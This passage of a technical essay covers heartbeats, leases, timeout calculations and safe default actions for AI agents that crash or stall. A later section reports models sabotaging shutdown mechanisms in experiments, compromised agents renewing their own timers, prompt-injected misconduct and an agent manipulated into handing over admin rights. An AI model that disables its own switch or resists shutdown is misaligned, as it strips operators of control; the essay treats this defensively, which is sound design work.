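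Suppose a firm had 100 coding agents working under Marcus that afternoon, all using Claude. Agents waiting for Claude make no calls to Marcus, so Marcus would normally have put all 100 tasks back on the board by about 14:32. At first this does no harm, since no other agent can take them. But suppose a supervisor has started 100 replacements for the agents that seemed dead. At 16:27 the replacements take the tasks, while the original agents get their answers from Claude and carry on. Marcus doesn't tell an agent that it has lost its task, so the firm now pays for two agents on each task.

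An agent's ordinary code usually keeps running when the model is down, and can report that it is waiting for the provider. The coordinator can then extend the lease, but it should also send the provider a small test request of its own. If that request succeeds, the fault is probably in the agent, for example an expired key, and the lease should run out as usual.

Coordinators should also count silent agents separately for each provider, as Kubernetes counts nodes for each zone. Suppose 30 of the 100 agents use one provider and 70 use another. If the first provider fails, all of its agents fall silent, but they make up only 30% of the total, which is below a 55% threshold. With a separate count for each provider, the coordinator can detect the failure and hold those agents' tasks, or hand the urgent ones to the other 70 agents a few at a time.

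A partial fault is harder to recognise. On 9 November 2026, OpenAI's *Elevated Errors On API* (2026) listed 14 affected components, including the one for agents. When only some requests fail, some agents continue and others fall silent, and the number of silent agents may never reach the threshold. In this case, the model errors that agents report are a better signal than their silence.

Switching providers isn't always possible. On 3 September 2026, users reported problems with Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok (Lyon, 2026, *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage*). Even if the second provider is working, other firms' agents may be switching to it at the same time.

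A coordinator also can't count on being able to start new agents. OpenAI's *Unable to start new Workspace Agent runs* (2026) reported a full outage of that function on 11 November 2026. APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage on Nov 11, 2026* (2026) put its length at 9 hours and 42 minutes. A coordinator that stopped slow agents during the outage to replace them would have had the same trouble as Redshift. An outage that long also shows why the extension for waiting agents needs a limit, after which a person decides what to do with the tasks.

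Some default actions should be exempt from the brake. When a trading agent is cut off from its model, its bids go stale no matter how many other agents are cut off too, so the exchange should cancel them on time. Kraken goes further and cancels clients' orders after its own downtime.

When the model is available again, the coordinator can let the 100 coding agents resume at ten a minute. It first extends all their leases by ten minutes plus the usual timeout, so that the last agent to resume still has its task.

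## How long to wait before acting

The timeouts described so far range from a few seconds for orders on an exchange to seven days for Voyager 2. To balance speed against false triggers, an operator needs to know how long working agents stay silent and how much harm would result from acting too early or too late.

### Speed and accuracy

Computer scientists call a program that watches for signs of life and reports which processes seem to have crashed a failure detector. As Chandra and Toueg pointed out, it may suspect a process that is still running and withdraw the suspicion later. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, describe its performance with three measures:

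- Detection time: how long after a crash the detector starts to suspect the process for good.
- Mistake recurrence time: how long it takes from the start of one false suspicion to the start of the next.
- Mistake duration: how long a false suspicion lasts before the detector corrects it.

A single accuracy figure would hide how often a detector makes mistakes and how long they last. Suppose one detector wrongly suspects a healthy agent for 4 seconds in every 16, and another for 1 second in every 4. Both are right 75% of the time, but the second makes four times as many mistakes. That hardly matters on a dashboard, but if every suspicion releases a file lock, the second detector wrongly releases locks four times as often. The length of a mistake matters for a status that corrects itself, but not much for a cancelled order, because the exchange doesn't restore the order when the next heartbeat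 arrives.

The usual timer restarts whenever a heartbeat arrives, and Chen and colleagues found two faults in this. A heartbeat that arrives unusually fast starts the next countdown early, so the countdown is more likely to run out before the next heartbeat arrives. And if the network delays the last heartbeat before a crash, detection takes that delay plus the whole timeout. Their detector instead counts from when the holder was due to send each heartbeat. If the holder sends one every *η* seconds and the detector allows each *δ* seconds to arrive, detection never takes longer than *η* + *δ*. The basic version needs synchronised clocks.

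In one worked example, the network loses 1% of heartbeats and delays the rest by 20 milliseconds on average. The detector has to notice a crash within 30 seconds, make at most one mistake a month and correct it within a minute on average. Sending a heartbeat every 9.97 seconds, with an allowance of 20.03 seconds, meets these requirements. The detector then makes a mistake only if three heartbeats in a row go missing or arrive late.

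### Scattered losses and long outages

A similar calculation works for the usual timer. Suppose the network loses each heartbeat with probability *p*, independently of the others, and *k* losses in a row set off the default action. Every false trigger then begins with one heartbeat that arrives and *k* that don't, which has probability (1 − *p*)*p*ᵏ. If the holder sends a heartbeat every *i* seconds, the average time between false triggers is

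*i* / ((1 − *p*)*p*ᵏ).

With a 60-second timeout, a heartbeat every 15 seconds and a loss rate of 1%, three losses in a row can be enough, as with Kraken's countdown at these settings. So *k* is 3, and the average time before a false timeout is about 15.2 million seconds, or 175 days. With a timeout of 62 seconds, the fourth heartbeat would normally arrive in time, so *k* is 4 and the average rises to 48 years. An operator should therefore avoid a timeout that is an exact multiple of the heartbeat interval.

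If a router restarts and cuts the connection for 90 seconds, the agent loses six heartbeats in a row, which should happen once in 480,000 years according to the formula. Monthly restarts would cause 12 false triggers a year, compared with about two from scattered losses. Sending heartbeats more often doesn't help, because the outage stops all of them. Only a timeout of more than 105 seconds would prevent these false triggers, since the next heartbeat may not be due until 15 seconds after the connection returns.

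Real networks sometimes lose many heartbeats in a row. For *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (2004), Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues sent about ten heartbeats a second from Switzerland to Japan for a week. The network lost only 0.4% of the 5.8 million heartbeats, but the losses came in 814 bursts, and the three longest lasted about 64, 85 and 113 seconds. Those three bursts would have caused three false triggers that week for an agent on that link with a 60-second timeout and 15-second heartbeats. If the losses had been independent, the agent would have had a false trigger about once in seven and a half years.

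Chen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that independence holds only if the holder sends its heartbeats far enough apart. *Quality of Service of Failure Detectors in the Presence of Loss Bursts* (2003) applies their measures to networks where independence doesn't hold. An operator can avoid assuming independence by logging how long working agents stay silent over a few weeks, including maintenance days, and counting how many silences exceed each possible timeout.

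### Weighing the two costs

A false trigger costs *F* dollars, and each second of delay after a real crash costs *d* dollars. Suppose an agent crashes *c* times a year and also suffers *N* network outages, whose lengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of *m* seconds. A timeout of *T* seconds then causes *N* exp(−*T*/*m*) false triggers a year. Ignoring the few seconds between the last heartbeat and a crash, the yearly cost is

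*F* *N* exp(−*T*/*m*) + *c* *d* *T*.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest timeout:

*T* = *m* ln(*F* *N* / (*c* *d* *m*)).

If the result is zero or negative, delay is so expensive that the operator should use the shortest timeout the heartbeats allow.

Suppose the overnight trading agent has 10 crashes and 100 outages a year, and an outage lasts 30 seconds on average. Cancelling its order by mistake costs $20, because the agent loses its place in the queue, while a stale order costs $1 a second. Releasing the file lock by mistake costs $500, because two programs may edit the list of positions and somebody has to repair it. An unreleased lock costs only 5 cents a second. The best timeout is 57 seconds for the order and 243 seconds for the lock. If both shared one timeout, the best would be 153 seconds.

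| Timeout | Yearly cost, order | Yearly cost, lock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 s | $870 | $7,510 | $8,380 |
| 153 s | $1,540 | $380 | $1,920 |
| 243 s | $2,430 | $140 | $2,570 |

With its own timeout for each resource, the firm pays about $1,010 a year, roughly half the cost of the best shared one.

Because of the logarithm, rough cost estimates are good enough. If a false trigger cost twice as much, the best timeout would rise by only 21 seconds. The length of outages matters more, since raising the average from 30 to 60 seconds would raise the best timeout for the lock from 243 to 445 seconds. An exponential distribution may also understate very long outages, like those between Switzerland and Japan, so when a false trigger is expensive, the operator should use the logged silences instead.

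### Fixed, declared and learned timeouts

A fixed timeout is easy to explain and test, and it suits a resource for which delay does the same harm whichever agent holds it. It works badly when agents signal at different intervals. A 60-second timeout lets an agent that signals every 10 seconds miss several signals, but it would expire between the normal signals of an agent that signals every three minutes.

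The Agent Status Protocol waits for 2.5 times the heartbeat interval that each agent declares, so two lost heartbeats in a row cause a false trigger. With 10-second heartbeats and a 1% loss rate, that happens every 28 hours on average. Fewer heartbeats should go missing in practice, because the protocol sends them over HTTP, which normally resends lost packets. At a 0.1% loss rate, the average is 116 days. Gosmar and colleagues allow a server to change the multiple but not to set it below 2. For a default action more serious than a notification, 3.5 would be better, because the agent could then lose two heartbeats in a row without triggering the action.

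Marcus instead sets the wait at a multiple of the median gap between the agent's own signals. Its documentation, including the list of settings, gives a default multiple of 1.5, as does a comment in the source code, but the constructor in the same file sets 5. An operator should therefore check which value the running system uses.

If a healthy agent's gaps follow an exponential distribution, half of them exceed the median, a quarter exceed twice the median, and in general 1/2ᵏ of them exceed *k* times the median. About 35% are therefore longer than 1.5 medians, and about 3% are longer than 5. If the 1.5-median threshold were used alone, the agent would lose its task at roughly every third gap.

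But Marcus also waits for the lease and its grace period to run out, which happens 240 to 450 seconds after the last signal. According to the source code, the median gap is typically about 47 seconds. Five times that is 235 seconds, so the multiple doesn't lengthen the wait for a typical agent. Halfway through a task, a multiple of 5 lengthens the wait only if the median gap exceeds 72 seconds, and a multiple of 1.5 only if it exceeds four minutes.

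The table shows how long an agent can be silent before each rule takes effect. The figures for Marcus are for a half-finished task and exclude the wait of up to a minute for its next check.

| Agent's usual gap | Fixed timeout | Agent Status Protocol | Marcus, multiple of 1.5 | Marcus, multiple of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 60 s | 25 s | 360 s | 360 s |
| 47 s | 60 s | 118 s | 360 s | 360 s |
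| 180 s | 60 s | 450 s | 360 s | 900 s |

The Marcus documentation argues that learning each agent's rhythm breaks the trade-off between fast detection and few false alarms. It improves the trade-off when agents differ, but somebody still has to choose what multiple of the median gap to wait. The median is also a poor guide to an agent's longest silences. If an agent logs ten decisions five seconds apart and then runs an eight-minute test suite, its median gap is five seconds, so a timeout of five times the median would expire 25 seconds into the tests. A high percentile of past gaps would be a better basis, with a fixed minimum wait until the agent has produced enough gaps to measure.

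### Degrees of suspicion

A timeout gives a yes-or-no answer. An accrual failure detector gives a number that rises as the silence continues, and each application chooses the level at which it acts. The detector of Hayashibara and colleagues records the gaps between recent heartbeats, fits a normal distribution to them and calculates

*φ* = −log₁₀(*P*),

where *P* is the probability that a working holder's next heartbeat would arrive even later than now. In theory, an application that acts when *φ* reaches 1 is wrong about 10% of the time. At 2 it is wrong about 1% of the time, and at 3 about 0.1%.

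If the gaps between heartbeats average 15 seconds with a standard deviation of 2, *φ* reaches 1 after 17.6 seconds and 3 after 21.2. If the network becomes erratic and the standard deviation rises to 6, *φ* reaches those levels after 22.7 and 33.5 seconds. Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* describes a current product that lengthens the wait in the same way. Akka's *PhiAccrualFailureDetector* documents a software library that uses the same formula with an adjustable threshold. According to the University of Illinois' *Suspicion Mechanisms in Cassandra*, that database takes 10 to 15 seconds in practice to detect a failure when the threshold is 5.

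One detector can support several default actions. In an example from Hayashibara and colleagues, a master program hands out jobs to workers. At a low level of suspicion, it stops sending new jobs to a silent worker. At a moderate level, it cancels the worker's unfinished jobs and gives them to others. At a high level, it removes the worker from its list and releases its resources. Spot's staged policy is similar but uses seconds instead of levels of suspicion.

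Operators shouldn't take the detector's probabilities literally. At a threshold of 8, the formula implies one mistake in 100 million heartbeats, so the week-long test between Switzerland and Japan should probably have produced none. But single lost heartbeats still caused mistakes at that threshold, and the mistake rate dropped markedly only as the threshold rose from 8 to 12. A lost heartbeat doubles the gap between arrivals, and a gap that long is almost impossible under a normal distribution fitted to punctual heartbeats. The detector was about as fast and accurate as Chen and colleagues' adaptive detector, so its advantage is flexibility.

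### Slow models and hung agents

All these rules are harder to apply to language models because their response times vary widely. Ruan and Zhang, who designed the AGNT2 payment network, estimate that a typical response takes 0.2 to 0.8 seconds and the slowest 1% take 5 to 20 seconds, with longer times for agents that reason at length or use tools. On AGNT2, two agents that deal with each other regularly can open a direct channel. Each treats the other as unreachable after three seconds without traffic. If an agent had to answer heartbeats itself, the other would mistake an ordinary slow response for a crash.

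AGNT2 therefore runs a small separate program, called a sidecar, beside each agent to answer heartbeats within milliseconds. The three-second timer then detects a dead machine or a broken connection, however long the model takes. The caller sets a separate time limit for the work in each request, and its sidecar warns if that limit is less than 1.5 times the response time the hired agent has declared for its slowest 1% of requests. If the agent declares 20 seconds, the limit should be at least 30 seconds.

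That allowance may be too small. Ruan and Zhang also ran three existing agent frameworks behind a prototype sidecar. They found that 95% of interactions finished within 3.4 seconds for LangGraph, 44.8 for AutoGen and 46.2 for CrewAI. These figures are rough because the runs had only 6, 23 and 8 interactions, but a 30-second limit would have cut off at least one in 20 of AutoGen's. Developers should base the declared figure on how long an agent's complete steps take instead of how long a model typically takes to reply.

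A sidecar's heartbeats are also weak evidence that the agent is working. If the agent's main loop hangs but its container keeps running, the sidecar can keep responding. A caller's time limit eventually exposes the fault, but an agent working alone overnight has no caller to set a limit.

For this reason, Gosmar and colleagues recommend sending the Agent Status Protocol's heartbeats from the main work loop instead. But if an agent has declared a 10-second interval and its loop stops for 46 seconds to wait for a model, the server marks the agent unreachable after 25 seconds, although nothing is wrong. Declaring a 46-second interval would prevent this, but the server would then take 115 seconds to detect a real crash.

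A loop that can do other work while it waits for the model avoids the problem. The draft seems to assume such a loop, since a heartbeat can carry the code "model-call" to explain a long wait. But the loop can also keep sending heartbeats if the model's reply never comes, so the draft adds a progress counter, which the agent raises each time it completes a step such as a model call, a tool call or a message.

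The agent can declare how long the counter may stay unchanged. If it stays unchanged for longer than that while a task is under way, the server marks the agent as "stalled" and notifies the observers. The server removes the mark at the first heartbeat with a higher count. Tasks waiting for approval, input or another agent don't count as under way, so the agent isn't marked as stalled if a person takes until the next morning to answer. All of this is optional in the draft, which reports no trials of it.

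### Using both signals

The two arguments concern different faults, so an enforcer can use both signals and give each its own timeout. For example, a sidecar could send a heartbeat every 10 seconds with the latest value of a counter that only the agent's main loop can increase. The sidecar stops sending heartbeats if it finds that the agent's process no longer exists. The enforcer treats the agent as gone after 25 seconds without a heartbeat.

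The limit for the counter depends on the longest normal step. If the slowest 1% of the agent's model calls take 60 seconds or more, then with AGNT2's factor of 1.5 the agent gives up on a call after 90 seconds. One retry brings the total to 180 seconds, so a limit of 200 seconds leaves a margin of 20.

| What happens | Heartbeats | Counter | When the enforcer acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine loses power | Stop | Stops | After 25 s |
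| The main loop hangs | Continue | Stops | After about 200 s |
| The model takes 80 s to reply | Continue | Pauses | Never |
| The agent waits for a person's approval | Continue | Pauses | At the deadline for the approval |
| The agent repeats useless steps | Continue | Rises | At the limit on the whole task |
| The network fails for 90 s | Don't arrive | Doesn't arrive | After 25 s, by mistake |

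A main-loop heartbeat with a 200-second timeout would also catch the hung loop, but it would take nearly three minutes longer than the separate heartbeat to detect the power failure. The separate heartbeat doesn't help with network outages, so an operator who expects them should use the cost formula to lengthen its 25-second timeout. During an outage at the model's provider, many counters stop together, and the enforcer should limit its response as in any mass failure.

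The counter should count only successful steps. If failed model calls also raise it, an agent that retries the same failing call all night appears to be making progress. Even then, an agent can keep raising the counter by completing one pointless step after another. The Agent Status Protocol lets the agent declare a maximum duration for a task, after which the server may mark the task as timed out, and this limit also catches such an agent.

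If the sidecar crashes, a healthy agent looks dead, so a supervisor should restart the sidecar well within the 25 seconds.

Some enforcers, such as Kraken's countdown, accept only one signal and have no field for a counter. The sidecar can combine the signals by renewing the countdown only while the counter keeps changing, like the background timer suggested earlier for trading agents. The two waits add up, so with a limit of 200 seconds for the counter and a 60-second countdown, a hung agent's orders can stay in the market for 260 seconds. That is far longer than the 57 seconds that suited the order in the cost example.

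The sidecar doesn't have to wait that long, because it is still running and can hold its own permission to cancel orders. If the counter hasn't changed for a minute, the sidecar can withdraw the agent's bids, which does little harm if the model was only slow. The agent keeps its file lock until the 200 seconds are up.

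## Which default actions are safe

Even a well-chosen timeout sometimes triggers by mistake, so the default action has to be tolerable when that happens. No action is tolerable in every case. Releasing a file lock is wrong if the agent is only slow, cancelling an order is wrong if it is a stop-loss, and notifying people achieves nothing while they are asleep. Leaving things as they are is right for Kubernetes when all its nodes fall silent at once, but it was wrong for Cursor's abandoned locks.

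Simply stopping can also be dangerous. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares an escalator, which a bystander can usually stop safely, with a chemical plant, where a sudden stop can cause a runaway reaction because the running process keeps heat and pressure in check. Operators therefore shut a plant down in a fixed order. In many plants, the loss of a signal or of power triggers a dead man's switch whose default action is a whole procedure that moves the process towards a safe state.

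### Six questions to ask before registering an action

- Is the result acceptable if the holder is in fact alive?
- Can somebody undo it?
- Can it run twice without harm?
- Does it need information that only the agent had?
- Will it still be right hours after the operator registered it?
- Who else relies on the resource?

An action may run twice because the enforcer can crash too, and it may restart with no record of having acted. Programmers call an action *f* idempotent if *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*) for every state *s*, so that repeating it changes nothing. "Set the balance to $50" is idempotent, but "add $50" isn't.

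An idempotent action can still be unsafe to repeat if something else happens between the two runs. Suppose a watchdog program tells a lock service to release agent A's lock, then crashes before recording that it did so. Agent B then acquires the lock. When the watchdog restarts, it repeats the command and takes the lock away from B. The command "release the lock if lease 33 still holds it" avoids this, because lease 33 was A's and B holds lease 34.

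| Question | Release | Cancel | Revert | Notify | Leave as is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable if the holder is alive? | If the resource refuses the old holder's commands | For most bids, but not for a stop-loss | If somebody can reapply a good change | Yes, unless false alarms are frequent | Yes |
| Can somebody undo it? | Not once the next holder has started work | Only with a new order, perhaps at a worse price | If the enforcer keeps the newer version | A correction can follow | Somebody can still act later, but losses remain |
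| Can it run twice? | If it names the lease | If it names the orders | If nobody has made changes in between | Yes | Yes |
| What might only the agent know? | Whether the resource is fit for use | Which orders protect a position | What depends on the new state | What it was doing | Whether delay does harm |
| Still right hours later? | If the next holder can use the resource as it is | Not if the agent has since added a stop-loss | Less so as others build on the change | If the contact is still on duty | Less so as losses grow |
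| Who else is affected? | The next holder | Anyone whose trades the order protects | Everyone using the new state | Whoever has to respond | Everyone waiting for the resource |

Leaving things as they are does well on most of these questions because they are mainly about harm done by acting. The operator also has to ask what happens if the holder is dead. For the overnight agent, leaving the stale order in place would do far more harm than leaving the file lock in place.

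### An agent halfway through moving a customer database

Suppose an online shop has an agent move 80,000 customers to a new database. All reads and writes pass through a gateway, a program with a routing table that lists which database each customer is in. The agent moves the customers in 80 batches of 1,000. For each batch, it does the following:

1. It has the gateway block changes to the 1,000 records.
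2. It copies the records to the new database and compares them with the originals.
3. It has the gateway switch all 1,000 customers to the new database in a single step.
4. It has the gateway allow changes again.

Each batch takes six minutes. The agent starts at 8 p.m. and expects to finish at 4 a.m. So it schedules a billing run, which reads only the new database, for 5 a.m. and the deletion of the old database for 6 a.m. A few minutes after midnight, it crashes after copying 600 of the records in batch 41. At that point, 40,000 customers are in the new database, 39,000 are in the old one, and the 1,000 in batch 41 can't change their records.

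None of the five simple actions is good enough by itself:

- Leave as is: the 1,000 customers stay blocked, and the billing run misses half the customers. The deletion then destroys the only complete records of 40,000 people.
- Notify: the same happens unless somebody responds before 5 a.m.
- Revert: the gateway sends everybody back to the old database, which lacks any changes the moved customers have made since. If each customer makes one change per 100 hours, and the moved customers have been in the new database for two hours on average, the shop loses sight of 40,000 × 2 / 100 = 800 changes. Four hours later, it would lose sight of 2,400.
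- Release: the gateway allows changes to the 1,000 records. If the agent is still alive, a customer may enter a new address in the old database after the agent has copied the record. When the agent switches that customer to the new database, the old address returns.
- Cancel: the billing run and the deletion don't happen, but the 1,000 customers stay blocked.

A combination works if the steps are in the right order. The gateway is the enforcer, and the agent needs a numbered lease for every command. If the gateway hears nothing for two minutes, it takes these steps:

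1. It ends the lease and refuses any further command that carries its number.
2. It puts the billing run and the deletion on hold.
3. It looks up batch 41 in its routing table. If the customers are still in the old database, it deletes the partial copies made under that lease. If the agent had already switched them, it keeps the copies.
4. It allows changes to the 1,000 records in whichever database the table lists.
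5. It notifies the staff that 40 batches are complete, that batch 41 needs checking and that two jobs are on hold.

If the agent is alive, it loses at most six minutes of copying, and it learns what happened when the gateway refuses its next command. A replacement can copy the batch again, and the staff can restart the held jobs. The gateway can repeat the procedure safely because it deletes only copies made under the old lease, and only for customers who are still in the old database, so the 40,000 moved customers keep their changes. The gateway keeps the routing table and the list of scheduled jobs itself, so it doesn't need the agent's memory. The procedure stays correct all night because the gateway reads the current table instead of a plan from 8 p.m.

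The lease should end first, because otherwise a live agent could switch the customers just after the gateway has allowed changes to the old records.

The replacement agent should restart batch 41 from the beginning, even if it finds a note that 600 records were complete, because customers may have changed those records since. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, argue that a saved state isn't necessarily a suitable place to resume. Their design resumes automatically only if there is evidence for the starting point and the recovery action is permitted. In their tests on files, a system could restore its saved state accurately and complete the task after resuming from a point the rules didn't allow, so a successful result doesn't prove that the recovery was sound.

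### Fallback procedures in published guidance

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) proposes that agents always set up a fallback in advance in case they are interrupted. In its example, someone turns off an agent that is scheduling a meeting for five people and has sent two invitations. A script that the agent launched beforehand tells the two invitees that the agent has stopped and that the meeting may not take place. OpenAI notes that such a fallback would also help when an agent crashes.

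The script has to run on a different machine, or it may fail when the agent does. The agent also has to update the script before sending each invitation. If it crashes between the two steps, somebody receives a puzzling message about a meeting they hadn't heard of. If the agent sent the invitation first and then crashed, somebody could turn up to a meeting that nobody has finished arranging.

OpenAI recognised that fallbacks become harder to maintain as tasks become more complex, and that some might themselves require an agent. It also gave an exception: shutting down a malfunctioning agent that is helping in a life-threatening emergency could do more harm than good. It left open whether users should approve an action only if it comes with a fallback. That would be a sensible rule for any action that leaves something locked, pending or half-changed.

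More recent work adds detail about what should happen after the stop. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for procedures to resume work safely if the interruption proves unwarranted, and for tracking any work the agent has delegated to others. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, defines a safe response to an interruption as one in which the agent stops making changes, holds or cancels queued operations, saves a checkpoint, reports that it has paused and waits for explicit permission to resume. The gateway's procedure is similar, but the tests require the agent to carry out these steps itself, which a crashed agent can't do.

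The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies, advises operators to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also recommends replacing long-lived passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job is complete. A crashed agent never completes its job, so these credentials also need a time limit, making them a kind of lease on the agent's authority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes interruptibility among ten principles for managing agents, but finds that the practices behind them vary considerably in maturity.

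The law provides less detail. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system or service. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it "in a safe state", but doesn't define that state. None of the 40 specifies the order of the shutdown steps. A Chinese rule for human-like AI services comes closest to specifying what to preserve, by requiring providers to store the relevant records when they stop or limit a service over a major security threat. A shop could therefore install a stop button without deciding what should happen to a half-moved database.

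### Why the agent shouldn't control its own switch

On Kraken, an agent can disarm its own timer with the same key it uses to place orders. Spot's clients can remove policies at any time, including those that Spot adds automatically. Polymarket offers no disarm operation, but an agent can leave the switch unarmed or keep renewing it. Under the Agent Status Protocol, an agent can end monitoring by sending the message meant for a clean shutdown.

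These arrangements work for crashes, because a crashed agent can't disarm or renew anything. They don't guard against misconduct, whether the cause is a flaw in the model or an attacker who has planted instructions in a web page the agent reads. A misbehaving agent can keep placing reckless orders while renewing the timer on schedule. Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised agent can send well-formed heartbeats indefinitely, so no liveness check alone can expose it. A progress counter doesn't help either if the agent can raise the counter itself.

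Experiments suggest that some models would interfere with a switch even without an attacker. Perez cites a study by Schlatter and colleagues that tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Perez notes that the scenarios were artificial, and that in a benchmark with realistic, harmless tasks the rate of resistance to shutdown was only about 16%. Neither figure measures how often agents resist in real use. But a model that would disable a shutdown script could also turn off Kraken's switch by sending a timeout of 0.

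Stronger identity checks solve only part of the problem. In Metere's runtime for supercomputers, a separate hardware device signs each heartbeat, and the coordinators grant a lease only if the device reports no tampering. This prevents a compromised computer from forging its permission. But as Metere writes, "Leases bound who may act, not what they compute." An agent that runs an approved program with false input still gets its leases renewed.

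### Blocking and forging heartbeats

An outsider can also trigger the default action deliberately by blocking the agent's heartbeats, either by flooding its connection with traffic or by controlling a router along the way. A rival trader could get the overnight agent's order cancelled and move up in the exchange's queue. An attacker could block the confirmation of a new firewall rule until the device restores an older, weaker one. When judging whether an action is acceptable for a live holder, the operator should therefore assume that an opponent may choose when it runs.

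Signatures don't prevent this, because a signed heartbeat can still fail to arrive. Sending it to several enforcers by different routes helps. When a lease in Metere's runtime is about to lapse, the supervisor sends heartbeats to every coordinator it can reach, so a single faulty coordinator can't cut it off. But most of the coordinators must agree before a lease is valid. With two or three coordinators, all must agree, so an attacker who disables one can pause every process. With four, the system can lose one and continue. The pause wastes computing time, which is much easier to accept than an unlocked file or an open port.

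The opposite attack is to fake signs of life. An outsider who has recorded an agent's heartbeats could replay them after the agent dies to keep its resources locked. Metere's coordinators reject replays because each signed heartbeat must carry a higher number than the last one used for a lease.

The enforcer must also check who sends a command to stop. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's.

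### Who may do what

The operator should register the default action, and the agent should be able only to renew the lease.

| Operation | Who may perform it |
|---|---|
| Register or change the action | The operator |
| Renew the lease | The agent, with signed and numbered heartbeats, up to a fixed limit |
| Extend the lease beyond the limit | The operator, or a separate program that checks the agent's work |
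| Disarm the switch | The enforcer, once it finds that the agent has left nothing locked, pending or unconfirmed |
| Set off the action early | The operator, or a monitor the agent can't alter |

Metere's runtime follows part of this scheme. An administrator must approve any change to the length of the leases, and each change cancels all current leases, so every process has to renew under the new rules.

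Kraken doesn't separate these rights, but the firm can do so itself by keeping the trading key in a small gateway program in front of the exchange. The agent places orders through the gateway, which blocks requests to disarm the timer. A separate watchdog can renew the timer with a weaker key, because Kraken also accepts the command from a key that can only cancel and close orders. Somebody who steals that key can cancel existing orders but can't place new ones.

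Limiting renewals caps how long a compromised agent keeps its authority. An attacker who takes over the agent at a random moment during an *L*-minute permit has *L*/2 minutes left on average and *L* at most. With one-hour permits, the average is 30 minutes. Ten-minute permits cut it to five, but the eight-hour database move would then need 48 permits instead of 8. A person asked to approve that many would soon stop reading them, so a program should do the routine checks and call a person only when a check fails. When a permit runs out, the enforcer should pause the agent's work instead of undoing it, because many healthy agents will also reach the limit.

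Ten minutes is too long to wait if somebody can already see the agent misbehaving. Under the Agent Status Protocol, the operator can quarantine the agent and revoke the credential it uses to report its status. The server then rejects the agent's heartbeats and marks it as unreachable after the usual timeout. The agent can't clear the quarantine itself, but it may still be running and have passwords for other services, so the operator must revoke those too.

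Finally, the operator has to test both whether the timer fires and what the default action does. For the database move, testers can interrupt the agent at four points in a batch: after the gateway blocks changes, during copying, after the switch to the new database, and after the gateway allows changes again. At each point, they can either kill the agent or only block its connection, then run the default action either once or twice. They can run these 16 tests on a copy of the system with invented customers. After each test, every customer should have one complete record in the database that the routing table lists, and be able to change it. Any late command from the old agent should fail.

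The operator should repeat these tests after every change to the system and at regular intervals, because a switch can stop working without anybody noticing. The enforcer's own password may have expired, or somebody may have tampered with the enforcer. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. According to Perez, they discovered the malware only because it accidentally shut the plant down.
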